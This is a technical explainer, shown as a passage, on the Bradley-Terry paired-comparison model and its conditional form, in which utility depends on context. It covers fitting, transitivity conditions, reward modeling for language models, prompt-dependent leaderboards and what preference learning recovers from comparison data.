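# Conditional Bradley-Terry and contextual utility models of preference

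## Paired comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A paired comparison is a judgment between two items, such as a reader picking the better of two translations. The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to turn such judgments into numbers. It assigns each item a number, its utility, and makes the probability of preferring one item to another depend only on the difference between their utilities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses that include chess, college sports, wine tasting, journal citations and the development of large language models. In that last use, the utility of an answer depends on the question, and a conditional Bradley-Terry model allows for this. It amounts to a separate Bradley-Terry model for each context, so most of its properties come from the plain model.

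### Why people compare instead of scoring

Bradley explained in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that paired comparison suits experiments with no natural measuring scale, such as taste tests, and that tasters judge more easily when they have few samples and their senses are not tired. Scoring each item from 1 to 10 instead requires every rater to use the scale in the same way throughout the session. A harsh rater's 6 may be a lenient rater's 8. When one rater compares two items, the harshness affects both and mostly cancels.

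People can make fewer errors when they compare two items directly than when they score each one, even though scores show which item is higher and by how much. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task, each randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons. For the areas of circles, the converted scores were wrong 18% of the time and the direct comparisons 6%. For distances between cities, the figures were 46% and 17%. The gap nearly vanished for advertising taglines (31% against 29%), where no right answer exists and "error" meant disagreement among raters. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. So people apparently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Still, a comparison yields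 only one bit, and according to the paper's mathematical analysis, comparisons are better only where their noise is low enough to make up for that.

Evidence from language tasks is weaker. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators either marked the errors in one translation at a time or chose between two. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, choosing raised agreement from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. These gains are very small, though choosing cost about a third less. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study with eight raters in which a rating took about 10.2 seconds and a comparison about 9.5, which was not a significant difference. Comparisons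 are cheap and need no shared scale, but whether they greatly improve agreement seems to depend on the task.

### The model in two forms

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out for chess tournaments in the 1920s, but they did not know that. In its ratio form, each item $i$ has a positive "worth" $\pi_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

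An item with twice the worth of another wins two times out of three. The logistic form replaces each worth by its logarithm, the utility $r_i = \log \pi_i$, which may be any real number:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. Its inverse maps a probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. Under the model, the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are $r_i - r_j$. A utility gap of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that the item with higher utility is preferred.

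Bradley and Terry's paper included a small example with pork roasts from hogs fed three diets. A judge compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet took part in ten comparisons. Bradley reports the wins and fitted worths for one of the two judges. The utilities are the logarithms of the worths, shifted here so that diet 2 has utility zero.

| Diet | Wins out of 10 | Worth | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
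| 1 | 7 | 0.532 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.299 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.168 | −0.576 |

The model gives this judge a 64% chance of preferring diet 1 to diet 2 (0.532 divided by 0.831, or $\sigma(0.576)$), the same 64% for diet 2 over diet 3, and 76% for diet 1 over diet 3. The odds for diet 1 over diet 3 are the product of the other two odds, $1.78 \times 1.78 \approx 3.16$. The other judge liked diet 1 least, so a single utility per diet cannot represent both judges' preferences. Context-dependent utilities address this kind of problem.

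An older model from psychology gives nearly the same preference probabilities as Bradley-Terry. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice. He supposed that each look at an item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge reports whichever impression is higher. He defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest case, Case V, the impressions of all items fluctuate equally, and the chance of preferring one item to another is the normal cumulative distribution function applied to the scaled difference of their typical values.

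Bradley-Terry follows from the same account with a different kind of noise. If each impression follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability is given by the logistic function. Hamilton and colleagues describe one motivation for using the Gumbel. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, and if it is the largest of them, its distribution tends to the Gumbel for most common kinds of stimulus. The choice of noise makes little difference in practice. Given the two 64% figures from the pork example, Thurstone's model predicts 76.3% for diet 1 over diet 3, and Bradley-Terry predicts 76.0%. The logistic form has simpler algebra, and Bradley noted that it has more extensions.

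### Fitting the utilities

In practice nobody knows the utilities, and the analyst has to infer them from the votes. The usual method is maximum likelihood: choose the utilities under which the observed votes would have been most probable. If the votes are independent, this means maximising

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{\text{votes}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

The Bradley-Terry model can be fitted by logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 in the column for one item, −1 in the column for the other and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is whether the +1 item won, and the regression coefficients, with no intercept, are the utilities. Every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so a computer can maximize it without getting stuck at a worse solution.

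The slope of $\ell$ with respect to $r_i$ equals item $i$'s actual wins minus its expected wins under the model. Every slope is zero at the peak, so each item's expected wins there equal its actual wins. In the pork example, diet 1's expected number of wins is $5 \times 0.640 + 5 \times 0.760 = 7.0$, and it won 7 comparisons. The fit depends only on each item's total wins and how many times each pair was compared.

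The Bradley-Terry model can predict preferences between items that were never paired directly. Bradley works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, in which versions 3 and 4 were never paired. Their fitted worths are 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time. This prediction comes entirely from how each did against versions 1 and 2. The inference needs a chain of comparisons linking the items and some upsets. If one item wins every vote, the likelihood keeps growing with that item's utility, so no finite value maximizes it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, due to Ford in 1957, that for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. When the data don't meet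 this condition, analysts commonly add a penalty on large utilities to keep the estimates finite.

One thing no amount of data can settle is where zero lies. Add 10 to every utility and each difference stays as it was:

$$(r_i + 10) - (r_j + 10) = r_i - r_j.$$

Adding the same constant to every utility changes neither the probabilities nor the likelihood of any set of votes. In the ratio form, this is equivalent to multiplying all the worths by a constant. Analysts resolve the ambiguity by convention, either fixing one item's utility at zero, as in the table above, or making the utilities sum to zero. A utility of 0.576 therefore places a roast only relative to the others, and doesn't show whether it is good or even acceptable.

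### Transitivity and the triangle condition

Giving each item a single number ranks the items and also constrains how strong the preferences between them can be. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability of preferring A to B. Preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if $p_{AC} \ge 1/2$ whenever $p_{AB} \ge 1/2$ and $p_{BC} \ge 1/2$. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then C does not usually beat A. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that $p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$ under the same conditions.

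Bradley-Terry satisfies both. If $r_A - r_B$ and $r_B - r_C$ are both non-negative, their sum $r_A - r_C$ is at least as large as either, and $\sigma$ rises with its argument. But this reasoning works for any rising curve, Thurstone's included. The logistic curve imposes something stricter. Write $L_{AB}$ for the log-odds of preferring A to B. Since each log-odds is a difference of utilities, going round a triangle gives

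$$L_{AB} + L_{BC} + L_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

Every utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the utilities cancel. Taking exponentials turns the condition into $p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{AC}\,p_{CB}\,p_{BA}$. This means that in three independent votes, one on each pair, the circular result "A over B, B over C, C over A" must be as likely as the reverse, "A over C, C over B, B over A".

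The condition is also sufficient, as long as no probability is 0 or 1. *The Bradley-Terry condition is L1-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) gives a short proof. Let R be any reference item with utility zero, and let every other item's utility be its log-odds of beating R. For any two other items Y and Z, the triangle through R, Y and Z balances, so $L_{YZ} = r_Y - r_Z$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. A table of preference probabilities therefore fits the model if and only if every triangle balances, and checking the triangles through one reference item is enough.

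Preferences can be consistently ordered and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the log-odds around any cycle to sum to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 75% of the time. These preferences rank A above B above C, and they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity because 75% exceeds 70%. But the log-odds are 0.847 for A over B, 0.847 for B over C, and −1.099 for C over A, which sum to 0.596. For the sum to be zero, people would have to prefer A to C 84.5% of the time. With equally many votes on each pair, the maximum likelihood fit gives about 66%, 66% and 79%. All three estimates are wrong, and collecting more votes would not correct them.

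Such a pattern can arise simply because a fixed share of raters clicks at random. This moves every probability towards one half and shrinks the log-odds of lopsided pairs proportionally more than those of close ones. Real cycles fit the model even less well. Georgakopoulos and Tyros mention three players who each beat the next in the circle 90% of the time. The log-odds around the circle sum to about 6.6, whereas the model requires zero. With equal numbers of games, the model's best fit rates all three players equally and predicts 50% for every pair. Models that allow cycles cannot represent each item by a single fixed number.

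Bradley describes a test of whether real data meet the condition. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities, but the model has only $n-1$ free utilities. The difference, $(n-1)(n-2)/2$, is the number of triangles through one reference item and gives the test's degrees of freedom. In the four-product taste test, which lacked one pair, two triangles remained to check. The misfit statistic was 2.02, about what chance would produce. Bradley wrote that in his long experience with food and consumer tests the model usually fitted well. Where it did not, he often found that one product had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have changed what people attended to when that product was in the pair. That record is encouraging, but it comes from small sets of similar products, and there is no strong reason to expect the model to fit preferences over free-form text equally well.

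### Use in training language models

The Bradley-Terry model is now often applied to free-form text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for making a language model behave as people want, developers take a prompt (the user's question or instruction), have the language model write two responses, and ask a person to vote for the better one. They then use many such votes to train a second neural network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called a reward, which is a utility in the sense used above. Fang and colleagues write the assumption behind this step as a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a vote for one response is $\sigma$ of its reward minus the other's. Training maximises the same likelihood as in the pork example, but a shared function replaces the separate utility for each item, so the reward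 model can also score responses that no one has compared. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that it writes responses with high predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

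## Utility as a function of context and response

An answer that suits one question may be useless for another, so the conditional Bradley-Terry model keeps the logistic rule but lets each response's utility depend on the context. The context is whatever stays fixed while someone compares the responses.

### Definition and an example

Let $x$ stand for a context, and $y$ and $y'$ for two responses available in it. A utility function $r$ gives a real number $r(x, y)$ to each response in each context, and under the model

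$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big),$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. The difference in the brackets is the margin, and it equals the log-odds of the preference.

The same $x$ appears in both utilities, so the model covers comparisons between answers to the same question, but not between answers to different questions. All the properties of the plain model hold within each context, including the triangle condition and the arbitrary zero. The definition does not constrain how utilities in different contexts relate, so a response may rank first in one context and last in another. Votes in one context therefore provide no information about another unless the analyst adds an assumption about the shape of $r$.

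Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. A plain answer explains that air scatters blue light more than red, while a technical answer derives how scattering depends on wavelength. The context is the reader, who is either a novice or an expert.

| Context | Utility of plain answer | Utility of technical answer | Margin of plain over technical | Chance that plain wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
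| Expert | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |

The margin changes by 3 from one reader to the other. This change is an interaction between context and response, which a plain Bradley-Terry model cannot represent because it uses the same margin for every reader. Adding 5 to both of the expert's utilities would not change the margin, because a term that depends only on context cancels in the subtraction. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that the expert benefits more from the technical answer than the novice does from the plain one, even though 2 is larger than 1.

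*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every prompt-response pair has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two utilities and picks the response with the higher total, so a given annotator's choice is deterministic. The probability comes from drawing an annotator at random, and it is logistic if the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Independent Gumbel biases, as in the plain model, meet this condition.

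On this account, the analyst's choice of what to include in $x$ matters a great deal. If $x$ contains only the question, the reader's expertise becomes part of the bias. The biases then come from two groups of readers, and a mixture of two logistic curves with different centres is not logistic. Including the reader's expertise in $x$ moves its effect from the bias into the utility.

### Three senses of "context"

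Research on choice uses "context" for at least three things: the circumstances in which someone chooses, the other options available, and the way the question is framed. The conditional model is meant to capture the circumstances, which include the prompt, the user's situation and the user's goal. An expert writing a children's book may want a plain answer, so $x$ should include her goal as well as her expertise.

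In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Fang and colleagues explain that the defining property of this extension is Luce's choice axiom, which requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same whatever else is available. They mention a well-known objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and a blue bus starts running on the same route. The axiom gives the car and each bus a one-third chance, but most people would expect the car to keep about half of the trips and the two buses to share the rest.

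The same thing happens with near-duplicate answers. The novice picks the technical answer 27% of the time when the plain one is the only alternative. If a second plain answer is added that is almost a copy of the first, with the same utility of 1, the formula cuts the technical answer's share to 16%, even though the novice has learned nothing new about either kind of answer. This problem can't arise in this form when the judge chooses between only two responses. It can return if the opposing response changes what the judge pays attention to, as Bradley suspected in some of his food tests. A utility that depends on the opposing response as well as on $x$ and $y$ falls outside the conditional model.

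The way the question is put includes such things as which response appears first. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, handle this with a separate term. If response $j$ comes first and response $k$ second, they write the chance that $j$ wins as

$$\sigma\big(r_j(x) - r_k(x) + b(x)\big),$$

where $b(x)$ is the position bias. This term depends only on the context, but it does not cancel, because it helps whichever response comes first instead of raising both utilities. Suppose that $b$ is 0.3 for the novice. The plain answer then wins 79% of the time when it comes first and 67% when it comes second. Averaging the two log-odds, 1.3 and 0.7, gives back the true margin of 1. An analyst who collects votes in both orders can therefore remove the bias.

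The wording of the question is harder to classify. "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which answer would you rather read?" call for different judgments, so that kind of wording works like a goal and probably belongs in $x$. Screen order does not affect how good a response is, so it belongs in $b$.

### Forms the utility can take

The definition puts almost no constraints on $r$, so the form assumed for $r$ determines what a vote in one context implies about other contexts. The table lists four common forms, where $\varphi$ is a list of measured features, and $w$ and $\theta$ are lists of weights.

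| Form | Utility | Prediction for a new context | Prediction for a new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate table per context | a free number for each $x$ and $y$ | none | none |
| Linear in joint features | $w \cdot \varphi(x, y)$ | from its features | from its features |
| Coefficients that vary with context | $\theta(x) \cdot \varphi(y)$ | from the fitted function $\theta$ | only if $\varphi$ describes the response and does not just name it |
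| Neural network on text | $f(\text{text of } x \text{ and } y)$ | for any text | for any text |

A separate table of utilities for each context assumes nothing about how contexts relate, but it needs many votes in each one. Sun and colleagues show how rare that is by contrasting two uses of Bradley-Terry. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. If the items are the models themselves and the prompt is ignored, there are more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, the items are individual responses, and $N$ of them typically come with only $N/2$ comparisons. Each response then appears in a single vote, and a table fitted to that vote would make the winner's margin infinite.

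One compromise is to fit one table to each group of similar contexts. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, tried this with the 57 subject labels of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The subject tables predicted comparisons between language models worse than a single pooled table did. Questions with the same label can demand quite different skills.

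Their own method learns the groups from the comparisons. It starts with an embedding of each question, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then repeats two steps. It fits a Bradley-Terry table to each group, then shifts each question towards the groups whose tables fit its comparisons and whose typical embedding is similar to its own. A question can belong partly to several groups, in which case the method averages the groups' probabilities rather than their utilities. Its predictions for a single question therefore may not satisfy the Bradley-Terry condition.

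A linear utility function replaces the tables with a single set of weights on joint features of the context and response. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Springall (1973), who wrote each item's utility as a weighted sum of its measured characteristics. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features.

For the sky example, let $t$ be 0 for the plain answer and 1 for the technical one, and let $e$ be 0 for a novice and 1 for an expert. The utility

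$$r(x, y) = -t + 3et$$

reproduces both probabilities. The novice's utilities are now 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the margin is the same. The product $et$ carries the whole interaction. A feature of the context alone would cancel, and a feature of the response alone would shift the margin equally for every reader.

The formula also gives utilities for cases nobody has voted on. A reader with $e = 1/3$ should be indifferent between the two answers. An answer with $t = 1/2$ has utility −0.5 for the novice and 1 for the expert. But these predictions are reliable only if utility is linear in $t$, and linearity implies that a half-technical answer is never any reader's clear favourite, which is hard to believe. An analyst could fix this by adding $t^2$ and its product with $e$, but would then have more weights to estimate.

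*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, uses linear features more narrowly, to adjust its ranking of language models for presentation. It gives each model its own utility and adds a weighted difference between the two responses for each measured presentation feature. Each feature has the same weight for every prompt, so a longer answer gets the same credit whether the user wanted an essay or a yes or no.

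**Varying-coefficient models**, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani set out in general form in 1993, relax this by making the weights on the response's features functions of $x$. In the sky example, the weight on technicality is −1 for the novice and 2 for the expert, and the linear formula makes it rise in a straight line between them. A varying coefficient could stay at −1 through a first physics course and then climb quickly. Utility is still linear in the response's features once the context is fixed, and the weights are usually assumed to change smoothly.

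When the items are language models, $\varphi(y)$ often just identifies the model, and each model gets its own function of the prompt. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) makes that function linear in the prompt's features. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models Evaluation* (2024) allows a more general function. With $n$ items and $d$ features, a linear version that also gives each item a baseline has $n(d+1)$ parameters. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) warns that this version tends to reduce to the global ranking, with little or no effect of context. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that the preference model has learned any interaction between item and context.

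The interactions can be large, though. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) fits the linear version to ten language models, using an Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes. Ten yes-or-no tags, such as "math" and "creativity", describe each prompt. To show how precisely the data determine the ranking, the paper computes joint confidence intervals for the utility differences. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly above it, and its worst is ten minus the number clearly below it.

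Grok-4 ranked first on creative prompts and last on complex coding prompts, and in both cases its 95% interval included no other rank. Qwen-Max ranked ninth on creative prompts and second on complex coding prompts. Many other differences were unresolved. For example, ChatGPT-4o ranked third on prompts with only the "math" tag, but the votes were compatible with any rank from first to seventh.

Grok-4's last place on "complex coding" deserves some caution because the category combines six tags, and the model adds their effects with no interaction term. The interval for that rank is calculated as if the effects were additive, so it excludes the uncertainty about whether they are. On prompts with only the "code" tag, Grok-4 ranked fifth, with an interval from third to eighth.

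Avelar Menendez and colleagues also found limits to a straight-line fit when they compared five older models using prompt length as the only feature. For prompts under 14 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), GPT-4-1106 was clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, the votes were consistent with any rank for every model. As prompts get longer, the slopes eventually matter more than the baselines, and the votes were not enough to distinguish the slopes.

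A neural network that takes text as input needs no list of features chosen in advance. Reward models usually take this form, which lets them score new responses to new prompts. This assumes that the network represents texts in a way that lets preferences carry over from one case to another, which is demanding because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong while leaving the text almost the same. The network also cannot use information missing from the text, so if a novice and an expert type the same question and nothing else in the input distinguishes them, it assigns each response the same utility for both.

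### Prompt-to-Leaderboard

The clearest large-scale example of a conditional Bradley-Terry model is *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary leaderboard gives each language model one utility for all prompts. Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to read a prompt $x$ and output a whole list of utilities, one for each competing model. If $\theta_A(x)$ is the entry for model A, then

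$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta_A(x) - \theta_B(x)\big).$$

Here $y$ identifies the language model that answers, and $r(x, y) = \theta_y(x)$. This is a varying-coefficient model in which a neural network supplies the coefficients.

The training data were 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 130 models. Each vote records only which of two models won on one prompt. If the network gave the winner too small a margin, training adjusts its weights to increase that margin. Since all prompts share those weights, the predictions for similar prompts move too. This sharing is essential because 130 models form 8,385 pairs, which leaves an average of about 180 votes per pair, even before dividing them by topic.

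A separate ranking for SQL, a language for querying databases, would have to rely only on votes on SQL prompts. Because the trained network shares information across prompts, it can produce a ranking for a single SQL prompt without new votes. It can also combine its predictions over many prompts to produce a ranking for a whole topic or a particular user. But if the network is wrong about SQL in general, combining predictions over more SQL prompts will not reveal the error.

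According to Frick and colleagues, the prompt-specific utilities captured differences between the models better than the pooled leaderboard did, and this advantage grew with scale, following a power law. They also tested the utilities by routing each prompt to the model with the highest predicted utility. In January 2025, their router ranked first on Chatbot Arena with a score of 1389, compared with 1364 for the best single model.

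A 400-point gap on the Arena's scale corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a 25-point gap corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons. The router achieved this modest gain only by choosing among existing models. The result is also a fairly direct test of the conditional model, because a router can beat the best single model only if the best choice varies by prompt and the network can partly predict it.

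The method generalizes to new contexts much better than to new responses. It can rank its 130 models on any prompt, but it can't rank a newly released model until people have voted on it and someone has retrained the network. A reward model that reads the response itself doesn't have this limitation.

### Later extensions and tests

Frauen and colleagues object to fitting utilities this way because the estimates are biased if the assumed family of functions is too narrow, and the usual confidence intervals may not be valid if it is as flexible as a neural network. They propose first estimating the preference probabilities, using any machine-learning method or even a language model as judge. For each prompt, their method finds the utilities whose differences come closest to the estimated log-odds. It then averages these utilities over prompts and corrects for errors in the estimated probabilities.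 The target is the true average utility if the conditional model holds, and a well-defined best fit otherwise.

But averaging utility again hides the interaction. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the plain answer's average margin in the sky example is −0.5, which is not the margin for either group.

Independent tests of routing have been less favourable. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The models picked by Prompt-to-Leaderboard answered correctly 76.5% of the time on average, against 77.0% for the best method. A simple nearest-neighbour rule, which picks the model that did well on similar past questions, also reached about 77.0%. The best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of an oracle, which chooses using advance knowledge of which models are right. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), with 33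 models and 21 datasets, found that most methods performed about the same and that several did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and learn little about individual questions. On their own nine-model benchmark, the questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but about 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. The oracle benefits from lucky answers, but these seem to explain little of the gap, since about 93% of it remained when they judged each model by the majority of ten attempts. Training eight routers on ten times as many questions, with larger networks and further tuning, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

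These benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, whereas Prompt-to-Leaderboard learned from human votes, which also reflect tone, length and taste. A prompt may well be a better guide to what kind of answer its writer will like than to which model will avoid a mistake. The results are therefore compatible with the gain on Chatbot Arena, but they suggest that much of the interaction between prompts and models is hard to predict from the prompt alone.

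Wu and colleagues reached a similar result using a different measure, the accuracy of predicted preference probabilities. They retrained Prompt-to-Leaderboard on three benchmarks with seven comparisons per training question, and on two of them it predicted worse than a single pooled table. The training effort was much smaller than the original, and the comparisons came from an automated judge's scores, so the result is mainly evidence that the method needs a lot of data.

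The paper's clustering method did better, but its default setting also used the result of one comparison between two models on each new question. Without that comparison, its prediction error was 11.6%, 8.3% and 1.3% lower than the pooled table's on the three benchmarks. With it, the error was 26.2%, 31.1% and 21.0% lower, so the single comparison reduced error more than everything the method could infer from the question's text.

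## Which preference probabilities a conditional utility can represent

All the methods so far assume that a utility exists in each context and try to estimate it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. A preference dataset is a list of triplets $(x, y^+, y^-)$, each giving a context, the winning response and the losing response, and utilities need not have produced this list.

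### From triplets to preference probabilities

Let $T_x(y, y')$ be the probability that a random triplet has context $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. The **conditional preference distribution** gives the share of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ in context $x$ that $y$ wins:

$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{T_x(y, y')}{T_x(y, y') + T_x(y', y)}.$$

If 3% of all triplets show the plain answer beating the technical one for a novice, and 1% show the reverse, then $\omega$ is 75%. It is defined whether the votes come from people or an automated judge, but only for pairs compared in the data.

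The conditional Bradley-Terry model can represent $\omega$ if and only if there is a positive function $h$ such that, for every compared pair,

$$\frac{T_x(y, y')}{T_x(y', y)} = \frac{h(x, y)}{h(x, y')}.$$

The left side is the odds that $y$ beats $y'$, which equal $e^{r(x,y)}/e^{r(x,y')}$ under the model. So $h$ is the "worth" in the original ratio form, which can now depend on context, and the utility is $r = \log h$.

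This factorisation is the triangle condition applied within each context, because every $h$ cancels around a triangle of responses. When some pairs are missing, checking triangles may not be enough. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that in general the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs, however long. For example, four responses compared in a square contain no triangle, but their log-odds must still sum to zero around the square.

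As in the plain model, no finite utilities fit if one response always beats another. If people compared only two responses in a context, the comparisons contain no cycle, so the model can match any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Most reward-model data look like this, since each response typically appears in a single comparison. Such data can rule out a particular form for $r$, such as a linear one, but not the existence of a context-dependent utility. Testing whether one exists requires contexts where the comparisons form cycles.

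### When winners and losers are independent

One way of producing data guarantees that the model holds. Someone draws a context, then draws the winner from a distribution $p_+(\cdot \mid x)$ and the loser from another distribution $p_-(\cdot \mid x)$, with neither draw affecting the other. The probability of a triplet is then a product, in which $c(x)$ is the chance of drawing context $x$:

$$T_x(y, y') = c(x)\, p_+(y \mid x)\, p_-(y' \mid x).$$

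Dividing by the probability of the reversed triplet cancels $c(x)$. With the context left out of the notation for the two densities, this leaves

$$\frac{T_x(y, y')}{T_x(y', y)} = \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} \div \frac{p_+(y')}{p_-(y')}.$$

This has the required form, with $h = p_+/p_-$. The utility is therefore the log ratio of the two densities:

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

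Here is a made-up example for a novice who asks why the sky is blue.

| Answer | Share of winners | Share of losers | Ratio | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Technical | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The plain answer beats the technical one in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of triplets and loses to it in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. It therefore wins 75% of their comparisons, which is $\sigma(1.10)$. The technical answer is equally common among winners and losers, so its utility is zero.

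Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can arrange this independence by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The model then holds exactly, but the utility describes the two generators, not necessarily anyone's judgment. If the good generator also produces longer responses, length will raise utility even if no reader cares about it.

The model can also hold without independence. Suppose researchers always show two different answers to a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The winner and loser are dependent, because the answer that won can't also have lost. This is possible because independence is a property of $T$, which includes both how often each pair comes up and how the votes on it split, whereas $\omega$ describes only the split.

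So the converse holds only up to the choice of data distribution. If $\omega$ fits the model, then some independent distribution has the same $\omega$, though it may not be the one that produced the data. The proof constructs such a distribution by drawing losers from any distribution $\mu$ that gives every response nonzero probability, and winners with probability proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{r(x,y)}$. If $\mu$ is uniform in the example above, each answer makes up a third of the losers, and the winners are 71% plain, 24% technical and 5% wrong. These shares differ from the ones in the table, but the preference probabilities for every pair are the same.

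Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for independence to look for misfit, at least in simple settings. Passing such a test would be reassuring, but failing it proves little, because even the ordinary practice of showing two different answers violates independence.

Dependence is more worrying when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, which the paper gives as a warning sign. Suppose an editor revises draft 1 into draft 2 and draft 2 into draft 3, and sometimes rewrites draft 1 directly as draft 3. For each pair of drafts, a reviewer judges the newer version better 90% of the time. Each step has odds of 9 to 1, so under the model the odds for draft 3 over draft 1 must be 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. The reviewer's figure is 90%, so no utilities can reproduce all three probabilities. Editing doesn't have to break the model, since the odds could happen to multiply correctly, but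 there is no particular reason to expect them to.

### What fitting recovers when the model is false

The usual training procedure will return utilities for the three drafts anyway. To say which ones, Pukdee and colleagues rewrite the training loss using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a predicted probability $q$ describes a true probability $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1 - p) \log \frac{1 - p}{1 - q}.$$

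It is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Let $w(x, \{y, y'\})$ be the share of the data that compares $y$ with $y'$ in context $x$, regardless of who wins. The expected loss is then

$$C + \sum_{x,\,\{y, y'\}} w(x, \{y, y'\})\; D\Big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x) \,\Big\|\, \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)\Big),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the utilities. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. If the true preferences fit the model, and the family of functions being trained is flexible enough, the divergence falls to zero and the fit is exact on every compared pair. For the three drafts, with equal weights, the fit replaces the three 90% figures by 84%, 84% and 96%.

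The closest model can get the ranking wrong even when most people prefer the better response in every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. People notice some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds of each vote are the true utility difference times an attention multiplier that varies from pair to pair. B's advantage over C is obvious, but A's advantages over both are subtle. At one setting of the multipliers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time.

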